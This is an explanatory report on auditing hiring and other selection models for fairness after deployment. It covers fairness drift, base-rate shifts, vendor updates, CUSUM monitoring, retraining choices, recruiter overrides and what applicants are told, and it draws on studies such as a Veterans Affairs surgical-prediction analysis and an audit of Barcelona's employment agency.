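Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes a March 2026 audit of the company's matching model that covered more than 29 million assessments of candidates who had declared their demographic details. An overall ratio from that many assessments would have very little sampling error, but an employer would still need results for its own jobs and cut-offs. A sensible auditor calculates the ratio for each job first, and combines jobs only if their results point in the same direction and the model works in the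 same way for each.

### What a lagged test costs

Suppose the hospital's training data end in December 2026. The hospital tests applicants in the first half of 2027, hires some of them that summer and receives their first annual ratings in the summer of 2028. By then the newest training data are 18 months old.

A model can lose accuracy as its training data ages. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) used about 1.35 million loans to compare ways of updating a model that predicted default. A model trained on loans from before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years. One retrained every year on the previous three years of loans averaged 0.661. The age of the training data may not explain the whole difference, because the amount of training data also differed. The study did not compare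 random and time-ordered tests or measure results by group.

The lagged test would be most informative if the hospital ignored the scores when hiring, because it would later have ratings for both high and low scorers. But it would then hire some people the model predicts will be unsuitable. If it uses the scores to hire, it avoids those hires but learns almost nothing about the people rejected for low scores, which is the selective labels problem again.

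The hospital can reduce the delay by splitting its existing records by hire date. It could train the model on the 600 technicians it hired first, choose between versions using the next 100, and test the chosen version on the most recent 300, who already have ratings. This is still a test on employees, and it is valid only if the hospital uses the predictors as they stood when each person applied. After the test, the developer can refit the model to all 1,000 records to make it current, but nobody will have tested the refitted version.

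Selection rates can be calculated without outcomes. The hospital could score this month's applicants without showing the scores to recruiters, and calculate the impact ratio as soon as enough people had applied. Amsterdam likewise tried a welfare model on later applications before deciding whether to adopt it. The hospital would have to wait for ratings only to check accuracy and predictive bias.

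For a small group, that wait may be impractical. If the hospital hires 60 technicians a year and 5% of them belong to the minority, it will take almost 17 years to collect ratings for 50 minority technicians. A vendor that serves many similar hospitals could collect them much sooner, if the jobs are similar enough to pool and the supervisors' ratings mean the same thing in each hospital.

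## Whether the scores stay valid and fair after deployment

The hospital's lagged test covers people who applied during one period. If the hospital starts using the scores in 2028, by 2030 the applicants and the job may have changed, and the hospital may be using a newer version of the software.

A model's scores are consistent over time if, apart from chance variation, they predict job performance about as well as they did in testing, with similar gaps between groups and similar errors for each group. Fairness drift is a change over time in how a deployed model's performance compares between groups, so it doesn't include a fall in accuracy that is equal for everyone. If accuracy falls only for a small group, overall accuracy may barely change.

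The simplest change is in who applies. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group's share of applicants rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, the overall selection rate falls from 72% to 56%, but the impact ratio stays at 0.50. An employer that watched only the overall rate might look for a new fault, even though the gap between the groups existed before the applicant mix changed.

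An organisation can also start using a model on a new kind of person. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged went on to have them. When the centre extended the model to a much broader population, the figure fell to one in 136, though it was still one in 22 among the original kind of patient. An employer could get a similar result if it screened trainees with a model built for senior technicians.

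The model's own decisions may change later applicants too. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a lender whose rejected applicants apply elsewhere, which triggers further credit checks and lowers their credit scores. Approvals can also lower scores, because borrowers who default lose points. A lender that starts by approving two groups at equal rates can therefore end up approving them at unequal rates. In hiring, a technician whom several hospitals reject gains no experience, and a model that rewards experience will score that technician lower next time.

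### When only the base rates change

Suppose a college closes its laboratory course, so that fewer applicants from group B would do the job well. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out what happens to a fixed model when only the base rates within groups change. It assumes that, in each group, good workers have the same distribution of predictors as before, and so do poor workers.

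1. The model computes scores from the predictors, so the good workers in each group have the same distribution of scores as before.
2. The cut-off has not moved, so the same share of good workers passes it and the true positive rate (TPR) stays the same. By the same reasoning, so does the false positive rate (FPR) among poor workers.
3. The people selected from a group are its good workers who pass and its poor workers who pass. With π for the group's base rate,

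selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

If the model's error rates were equal across groups before the change, they remain equal afterwards. Selection rates need not:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 63% |
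| Impact ratio (B to A) | – | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The same model with the same cut-off now fails the four-fifths rule. When the base rate falls by one percentage point, the selection rate falls by TPR − FPR, here 0.6 of a point, so the selection rate of a more accurate model falls further. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model with any predictive power can have equal selection rates before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups offset each other. With these error rates, both base rates would have to move by the same amount.

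The assumption suits a disease that a patient either has or doesn't have, but it suits job performance less well, because a "good worker" is usually someone above a cutoff on a continuous scale. If group B's average performance falls, its remaining good workers will tend to be closer to the cutoff and score lower. Suppose performance and scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.81, which gives the same starting rates of 80% and 20%. If group B's average performance then falls until only 30% would do well, the true positive rate drops to about 76% and the false positive rate to about 15%. The selection rate is 34% instead of 38%, and the impact ratio is 0.67.

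The assumption also fails if the job changes, because different people then count as good workers, or if applicants learn to raise their scores without becoming better at the work. Asiaee and Aryan's experiments do not test how often the assumption fails, because they used simulated data and census records that were resampled so that it would hold.

They propose estimating the new base rates and giving each group its own cut-off. In a simulation, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the combined gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15. An employer probably couldn't use this method, since *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* describes group-specific cut-offs as illegal in hiring.

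### Leaked questions and applicants' language models

The review lists leaked questions and coaching among the reasons a deployed model may do worse than it did in testing. Suppose the same model is used when both groups have base rates of 50%, but 30% of group A's applicants find the answers online and all of them pass. Group A's true positive rate rises to 86% and its false positive rate to 44%, so its selection rate rises to 65%, while group B's stays at 50%. The impact ratio is 0.77, almost the same as after the fall in base rates, but here the employer should replace the questions.

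Language models raise a similar problem for anything an applicant writes. On the online labour platform Freelancer.com, workers bid for jobs with a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before generative AI, a proposal closely tailored to the job signalled the worker's ability, so employers valued it. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 did.

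In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened when the platform gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned instead to workers' histories on the platform.

Callbacks show how employers reacted, so this is only indirect evidence about job performance. It is still a warning for anyone using a fixed model. Employers gave tailored letters less weight after noticing that they had become easy to produce, but a model trained on older letters would keep rewarding them. When this kind of change in the link between predictors and outcomes makes a previously unbiased model biased, computer scientists call the result emergent bias.

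Emergent bias could arise after deployment if some groups use language models more than others. Suppose using a language model adds 5 points to a person's score on a written exercise, and 60% of men and 40% of women use one. Men's average then rises by 3 points and women's by 2, which creates a one-point gap with no change in anyone's skill.

Using language models is not necessarily cheating, because employees now use them at work too. The hospital has to decide whether the exercise should measure unaided writing. If so, the hospital could supervise it. If not, the hospital could let everyone use the same tool, but would then need new evidence that the scores predict performance.

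### Vendor updates

A buyer may not know that its model has changed. If a vendor releases a new version in March, a hospital using the model will score its February and April applicants with different formulas. If the new version gives everyone slightly higher scores, more applicants will pass a cut-off of 3.4.

The hospital can check this by keeping a fixed set of old applications and scoring them with both the old and new versions of the software. Suppose the set contains 100 men and 100 women, and the old version passes 40 men and 36 women. If the new version passes 40 men and 30 women, the impact ratio has dropped from 0.90 to 0.75. The applicants are the same, so the drop must come from the software. If the screener is built on a language model, the hospital should also run each version several times, because scores can vary between runs.

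Updates to language models deserve particular care because Gao and colleagues found, in name-swap tests, that newer models can reverse the direction of a gap. An employer that audited its screener with an older model and then upgraded would have no evidence about whether the new model was fair.

Hospitals that buy prediction models already have trouble with updates. Davis, Walsh and Matheny explain that a licence may bar the buyer from recalibrating or retraining a model, and that the vendor may not have documented the model's training well enough for the buyer to try. They want vendors to publish their maintenance plans and tell every customer about new versions. An employer could write both requirements into the contract, along with a right to test each new version before it goes live and to keep using the old one until then.

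### Ten years of surgical predictions

The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from medicine. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on data from 2013, without using race or ethnicity, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then compared the models' performance for Black and white patients, and for women and men, every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

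The study followed two versions of each model. One stayed as it was in 2013, and the other was recalibrated whenever monitoring software detected that its calibration had worsened among patients as a whole. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without refitting the model. Over the ten years, the mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

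At the start, the models classified women correctly more often than men, by 9 to 13 percentage points. But the readmission and pneumonia models also caught a smaller share of women's complications than of men's. The gaps then moved in different ways:

| Comparison | Without updates | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, by race | Gap stable | Little effect on the gap |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by race | Gap grew, because accuracy fell faster for Black patients | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
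| Readmission accuracy, by sex | Gap grew | Gap returned to near its original size |
| Mortality accuracy, by sex | Gap grew | Gap grew less |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by sex | Gap grew | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia calibration, by sex | Gap narrowed, because predictions for men got worse | Predictions improved more for men, leaving a larger gap than without updates |

The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. Without updates, the gap between men and women grew on one measure and shrank on another. An organisation therefore has to decide beforehand which gap matters for how it uses the scores.

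Davis and colleagues think the updates helped men more because there were far more of them (1,580,989 cases against 158,677). A correction fitted to everyone mostly reflects the majority's errors. Suppose the hospital's technicians were 91% men, and its model had come to over-predict men's ratings by 0.2 while remaining right about women's. The average error would be 0.18. Subtracting 0.18 from every prediction would make men's almost exactly right but under-predict women's ratings by 0.18. Subtracting the same amount from every prediction can't reduce the difference between the two groups' errors.

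The study was exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual. The estimates for women were also imprecise. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) provides some similar evidence from lending. The racial gap in approval rates varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points across test years and was least stable under simulated recession conditions.

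An employer can safely apply the general finding that one fair result is not enough to show that a model is fair, and that each update needs its own check by group. The sizes and directions of the gaps are specific to surgery. The researchers also knew every patient's outcome within a month, whereas the hospital waits a year for ratings and never gets them for people it rejected.

Recalibration also matters less in selection. It usually leaves people in the same order, so an employer that always interviews the 30 highest scorers would still interview the same people. Recalibration would change decisions only for an employer that uses a fixed cut-off score.

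### What to monitor, and how often

Much of the useful information is available long before anyone has a performance rating:

| What to watch | When it is available | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' group, qualifications and type of job | As people apply | The model is scoring people unlike those in the test |
| Each predictor's average and missing values, by group | As people apply | New applicants, a faulty data feed or a new application form |
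| Share of correct answers to each question | As people apply | A sudden rise on one question suggests a leak |
| Average scores and selection rates, by group | Once enough people have applied | Almost any of the causes above |
| Scores for a fixed set of old applications | At every software update | The software has changed |
| Scores compared with later ratings, by group | A year or more after hiring | The scores have lost validity or become biased |

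Asiaee and Aryan show how to go further without outcomes. If their assumption holds, the selection-rate formula also works in reverse:

base rate = (selection rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Group B's selection rate of 38% gives (0.38 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60 = 0.30, which is correct. But group A's rate, which the leak raised to 65%, would give 0.75. The employer would conclude that group A's applicants had become much better, when a third of those it selected would now do the job badly. The method also needs plenty of data. In a simulation, it needed roughly 500 recent applicants per group to bring the gap in selection rates below 0.05.

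Small numbers limit ordinary monitoring too. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital each quarter, the hospital will need more than two years to reach the 900 applicants in each group needed to detect a difference between selection rates of 20% and 15%. Testing more often without more data mainly produces false alarms.

One solution is to track the evidence over time with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each check, the monitor subtracts the tolerated gap from the observed gap and adds the result to a running total, which it keeps at zero or above. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Suppose the hospital tolerates a gap of 0.10 and sets the limit at 0.10. Gaps of 0.12, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.15 give running totals of 0.02, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth check.

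The delay can be long. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a test of such a monitor on 21 combinations of model and data. The monitor flagged nine almost at once because their gaps were above 0.1 from the start. It did not flag another five until seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and it never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.010 to nearly 0.13 but did not stay high long enough to trigger a flag.

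A vendor with millions of assessments will detect even changes that are too small to matter. Changes near the cut-off deserve the most attention, because errors in the scores of applicants far from it don't change anyone's chances of selection.

The oldest advice on how often to check that scores are still valid comes from work on biodata, which are questionnaires about an applicant's background. Psychologists compare the answers of successful and unsuccessful employees and build a scoring key that gives points for answers typical of the successful ones. This is an early form of the technique that selection models use. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* cites advice from 1977 and 1982 to re-validate these keys every two to three years and to build a new key if validity has fallen.

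Biodata scoring keys vary widely in how long they stay valid. Van Rijn (1992) reports in *Biodata* that one key's correlation with the outcome fell from 0.74 to 0.07 in five years, while another was still effective after 38 years. The researcher behind the second key credited up-to-date questions, strict confidentiality of the key and a very large original sample. An employer that waited three years to recheck the first key could have kept using it long after it stopped working. The US Office of Personnel Management warns in *Biographical data biodata tests* that employers may need additional samples to monitor whether the questions remain valid for future applicants.

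The hospital could reasonably review applicants and selection rates every quarter, check each software update before using it, and compare scores with ratings every year. It could re-validate the whole model every two or three years, or sooner if the job or the applicants change noticeably.

### When to retrain

Retraining is only one of several responses, and it helps only with some causes:

| Likely cause | Sensible first response |
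|---|---|
| The mix of groups changed, but results within each group did not | Leave the model alone |
| Base rates changed, but error rates did not | Look at recruitment, and recalibrate if anyone reads the scores as probabilities |
| Questions leaked | Replace the questions |
| Language models changed what an exercise measures | Redesign or supervise the exercise, then validate it again |
| A vendor's update changed the scores | Return to the old version until the new one passes its tests |
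| The link between predictors and performance changed | Retrain on recent data |

The review suggests considering retraining if validity falls or if bias or group differences grow, and weighing the benefit against the cost. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that refitting a model only to recent data discards what the older data showed, may pick up chance patterns if the sample is small, and may work no better than recalibrating the existing model. The hospital hires only 60 technicians a year, so it would do better to add the new records to the old ones, unless the job has changed so much that the old ones would be misleading.

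Sometimes an employer should stop using the scores for a while. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a hospital temporarily disabled a sepsis-prediction model after its alerts rose by 43%. An employer should decide in advance how large a change would justify a pause and how it would choose applicants in the meantime.

The developer has to test a retrained model by group again, because the old model's good results do not carry over. The new training data may also reflect the old model's influence. Suppose the hospital gives extra coaching to new technicians with low scores, and they go on to earn good ratings. A model retrained on those ratings will predict good ratings for similar technicians, even though these technicians did well because of the coaching. The developer can allow for this only if the hospital has recorded who received the coaching.

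## Whether people use the scores consistently

Recruiters decide whom the hospital interviews, and two recruiters may treat the same score differently even if the model's scores stay accurate for men and women. Consistent use means that the hospital scores all applicants for a job with the same version of the model and applies the same cut-off. The hospital also gives the score the same weight against other evidence, such as the letter, and has one set of rules for when a recruiter may override the result.

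Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each score above the cut-off. The scores have no predictive bias, and if recruiters followed them, the impact ratio would be 1.00. Instead, recruiters make some exceptions:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the cut-off | 40 | 40 |
| Passed, but a recruiter turned them away | 4 | 8 |
| Failed, but a recruiter interviewed them anyway | 10 | 4 |
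| Interviewed | 46 | 36 |

The impact ratio is now 36 ÷ 46 = 0.78. For each group,

interview rate = s × (1 − v) + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of people who pass the cut-off, v is the share of those whom recruiters reject, and u is the share of the others whom recruiters interview anyway. v is 10% for men and 20% for women, while u is 17% for men and 7% for women. An auditor who only counted overrides would find 14 for men and 12 for women and might see no problem. With so few people, neither the difference in v nor the difference in u is statistically significant, so the hospital would need more data before blaming its recruiters.

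Applying the same rule to everyone can still produce unequal results. For example, if recruiters may interview anyone a current technician recommends, and most technicians are men who know other men, the rule will mainly help men.

### Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through the whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

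1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

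Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. An audit of overall rates would have found little wrong, but the shortlists were less equal:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
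| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The table covers shortlisting and the hiring figures cover a later step, so a gap in shortlisting can disappear by hiring if employers choose a larger share of the women on their shortlists than of the men. The hiring figures may also be incomplete, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. The salary bands must leave out some records, since men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any band.

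Other groups also had low shortlisting rates. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. They shortlisted only about ten of the 285 candidates recorded as non-binary or other (3.5%). Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Analysts or employers might have excluded them, they might never have registered, or someone might have removed their records when preparing the data.

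The auditors could not establish where the gaps arose. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency does not record whether they do so. Nor does it record the keywords they search, the profiles a search left out or the reasons for a rejection. Neither the agency nor the auditors could see how the platform matches and ranks candidates. The data lacked gender for 24% of records and country of origin for 14.5%, and contained nothing about individual candidates' skills or experience.

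Galdón-Clavell therefore treats the gaps as evidence of unequal outcomes, to which candidates' characteristics, the platform and the analysts may all have contributed. The paper's conclusion about full-time jobs is less cautious, ruling out candidates' preferences as a cause because analysts do the matching. Analysts could still have been responding to candidates' availability, which the data do not include.

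Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Overall shortlisting rates also fell from about 18% to 9%, probably because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving both groups' rates would alone have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position improved. If the groups were equal in size, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have raised a warning in 2017 but not in 2022. The paper found no record of retraining or a deliberate attempt to close the gap.

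Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the firm whose method the audit used. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell. TalentClue is a search platform, and the auditors did not know whether it contained a trained scoring model. The audit is therefore weak evidence about selection models, but it shows that an organisation may know little about its own hiring process.

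### Following biased recommendations

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch a biased model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 online participants in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so participants who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

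Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. They then saw recommendations that the researchers had made to look like an AI system's. For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | Chance that a participant chose two White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% |
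| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

Participants' opinions of the recommendations did not reliably predict their behaviour. Even those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by about 49 percentage points, on average, when the recommendations strongly contradicted racial stereotypes, but by only 4 points when the recommendations strongly matched the stereotypes. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates tended to make less stereotyped choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

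The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment shows that a biased tool can settle close decisions, but not that people would reject a much better candidate on its advice. The participants were also not professional recruiters, although their hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis.

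People may partly correct a biased tool without realising it is biased. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 people pre-selected job applicants using scores that they could edit. About 60% of those who received biased scores did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly. Yet the group with biased scores edited them more than the group with unbiased scores did. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the people being scored were more likely to miss the bias.

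Reviewers can also add their own bias by following a tool only when it confirms what they already believe, which psychologists call selective adherence. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants did not generally defer to an algorithm but were more likely to accept its negative assessments of people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

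A model that is equally accurate for both groups can then lead to unequal errors. Suppose the hospital's model wrongly rejects ten good applicants from the majority and ten from a minority. If recruiters reverse five of the majority rejections but only two of the minority ones, the hospital loses five good applicants from the majority and eight from the minority.

### Managers and judges who override scores

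According to *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify it or its results, but their changes tend to make decisions less valid. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides detailed evidence from 15 firms hiring for similar service jobs, which resembled data entry or call-centre work. Managers saw a green, yellow or red test rating for each applicant but could hire whomever they preferred.

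For each person hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired. They divided the total by the largest number possible for that set of applicants and vacancies. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The manager has passed over two green applicants for the yellow one, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average exception rate in the study was 22%.

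Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% less time in the job, even after the researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for differences in applicants' ratings. Time in the job mattered to these firms because they paid for weeks of training and half of all workers left within about 99 days. Data from the firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

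The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the red ones. The difference between passed-over green applicants and the yellow applicants hired first was only about 4%, and the estimate was imprecise.

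Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so they couldn't distinguish a green applicant who turned down a job from one whom the manager ignored. Their controls reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. The results are also averages, so some individual exceptions may have been wise. The study mainly measured how long people stayed in the job, which can't show whether overrides disadvantaged a particular group.

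Evidence from the courts shows that people also respond to how a tool presents its results. Kentucky judges deciding on bail saw whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that 90% of cases were in these two categories just before the law, but judges granted release without money bail in only 32% of those cases.

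*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) isolates the effect of a lenient recommendation by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points received the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their risks were similar. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases. Albright thinks it made the consequences of mistakes less serious for judges, who could share the blame with the legislature. If the hospital's software started displaying "recommended" beside every score above 3.4, recruiters might likewise change their decisions without any change to the model.

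Judges may also pursue aims that the tool does not include. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia systematically departed from the tool's recommendations when sentencing. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. A working-paper version of the study reports that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge may reasonably think that a young person deserves a lighter sentence, so an override that makes prediction worse is not always a mistake.

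The judges may also have been more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was White. This finding comes from a 2019 abstract of an early version of the study, so it deserves less confidence than the published findings.

### When discretion helps

The best evidence for discretion comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have also received a list of 100 candidates from a recommendation model, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided the share of women with searchable CVs whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men:

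| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone, if recruiters had contacted its top candidates | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the model's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

The group that used the list had a ratio of 0.791 among candidates they took from it and 0.876 among those they found afterwards. During the study, Jobindex's search results hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. The researchers suspect that the model learned its bias from earlier years, when the results still showed these details.

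Recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often because of the industry or the difficulty of the job, so the conditions were not assigned at random. The model's top candidates were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699), which suggests that the two sets of jobs differed from the start. The comparison between the model and the recruiters is more convincing than the claim that using both is best. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

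The ratios do not account for qualifications, and Jobindex does not know whom employers hired. But candidates' replies showed no evidence that more balanced lists were less relevant. Candidates were very slightly more likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced.

These recruiters corrected a biased tool more successfully than the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, perhaps partly because they had other options. The recruiters could search the whole database and usually had to contact 15 to 25 people, whereas the participants had to choose three of five candidates in four minutes.

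Skilled reviewers can become careless when a tool is good. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality tool. They also describe a study in which a tool supplied lists with equal numbers of men and women. These lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but bias persisted where the people choosing had strong preferences.

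A recruiter's judgement is most useful when the recruiter has information that the model lacks. If the software has read "7 years" as "0.7 years", the recruiter should correct it. A feeling that an applicant would not fit in is a much weaker reason to override a score, because it may reflect the recruiter's prejudices and nobody can check it. The hospital could limit overrides to a short list of reasons and require recruiters to record the reason each time. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that firms might cap the number of exceptions.

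Score banding, which treats all scores within a range as equal, gives recruiters some freedom without allowing individual overrides. The hospital might treat everyone between 3.3 and 3.5 as tied and choose among them by interview. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* describes banding as legal as long as the employer does not use protected characteristics to choose within a band. The interviewers still need common criteria, or their choices will again be inconsistent.

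Whatever rules the hospital chooses, it should record each applicant's score, the model version, the cut-off, what the recruiter saw on screen, the decision and who made it. An auditor can then compare the impact ratio before and after recruiters act, and calculate override rates for each group. Later performance ratings will show whether applicants whom recruiters advanced despite scores below the cut-off did well in the job if hired. Applicants whom recruiters turned away will have no ratings, but a second recruiter could reassess a random sample of them without seeing the first decision.

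### What applicants are told, and what they can do

*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* says that employers should at least tell applicants that a machine-learning model is evaluating them. Employers may be reluctant to do this. Applicants tend to dislike algorithmic assessment, especially when it scores their facial expressions, and the review warns that this may make lawsuits more likely. Some researchers think applicants would react better if they were told how the developer built the model and how well it predicts performance.

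Telling applicants beforehand is more useful than telling them after a rejection. An applicant who stammers could ask for a written exercise before software transcribes and scores an interview. If the applicant learns only after being rejected, the hospital may already have filled the job.

An explanation of the score can help a rejected applicant correct a mistake. The hospital's model gives an applicant with 70 points on the practical test and four years' experience a score of 3.5. If someone mistakenly enters one year instead of four, the score falls to 3.2, below the cut-off of 3.4. The applicant could spot the mistake in a list of the information the model used, but not from a notice that "other candidates were stronger".

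An explanation can also show an applicant what to change. Someone with 60 points on the test and five years' experience scores 3.3, and four more points would raise this to 3.42. This advice is useful only if the hospital keeps the same model and cut-off until the person applies again. The advice may also encourage applicants to practise for the test without becoming better technicians, which would make the scores less valid.

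Discrimination is much harder to prove from an explanation of one applicant's score than from results for whole groups. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, argue that greater transparency could help applicants act against discrimination. If the hospital tells a woman that a career break lowered her score, she can ask what evidence links career breaks to worse work. But she can't tell how many men lost points for the same reason, or whether the model rejects women more often, without group results that only the employer or its vendor is likely to have.

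An accurate explanation of the score may also be irrelevant to the rejection. If a recruiter turned away an applicant who scored 3.5, the applicant needs the recruiter's reason. Barcelona Activa could not reliably have given rejected candidates such reasons, because its analysts did not record them.

An applicant who finds a mistake also needs someone with the authority to change the decision. The hospital could let rejected applicants ask for a review by a recruiter who had no part in the first decision. That recruiter should assess the application before seeing the score, since Wilson and colleagues found that people followed biased recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were unimportant.

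## How the checks depend on one another

The hospital's auditor may answer every question on the list, but some of those answers depend on others. A finding of no predictive bias means little if the ratings it is based on are unfair, and a good impact ratio means little if it was calculated from the wrong people.

An auditor can trace these connections by listing the inputs to each calculation. An impact ratio needs scores, a cut-off, group membership and a sample of the right people. It doesn't need outcomes, so it still correctly describes the model's decisions when the outcome label is biased. A true positive rate needs the same inputs plus a trustworthy outcome label.

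| Check that failed | Later results it undermines | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample resembles applicants | Error rates calculated on that sample, and fairness repairs tuned to it | A separate test on real applicants |
| Outcome label is fair | Accuracy, calibration, predictive bias and error rates by group, both in testing and in later monitoring | Impact ratios, a second outcome measure, and calculations of how much label bias would overturn a finding |
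| Predictors mean the same in every group | Name swaps and checks that the model is blind to group membership, since both can pass while a faulty predictor lowers one group's scores | Accuracy by group against a sound label, and comparison with a more careful measurement |
| Test sample resembles applicants, and is fresh | Every rate from the test, including the impact ratio and any claimed improvement | Studies of the label and predictors, and selection rates among new applicants |
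| Applicants, base rates and job are still the same | The test's selection rates and predictive values, and often its error rates | Current selection rates, and later outcomes by group |
| Software is still the same | Every earlier result about the scores | The job analysis, studies of the label, and a fixed set of applications scored again |
| Recruiters use the scores consistently | Any conclusion about who gets interviewed that rests on scores alone | Tests of the scores themselves, and records of final decisions |

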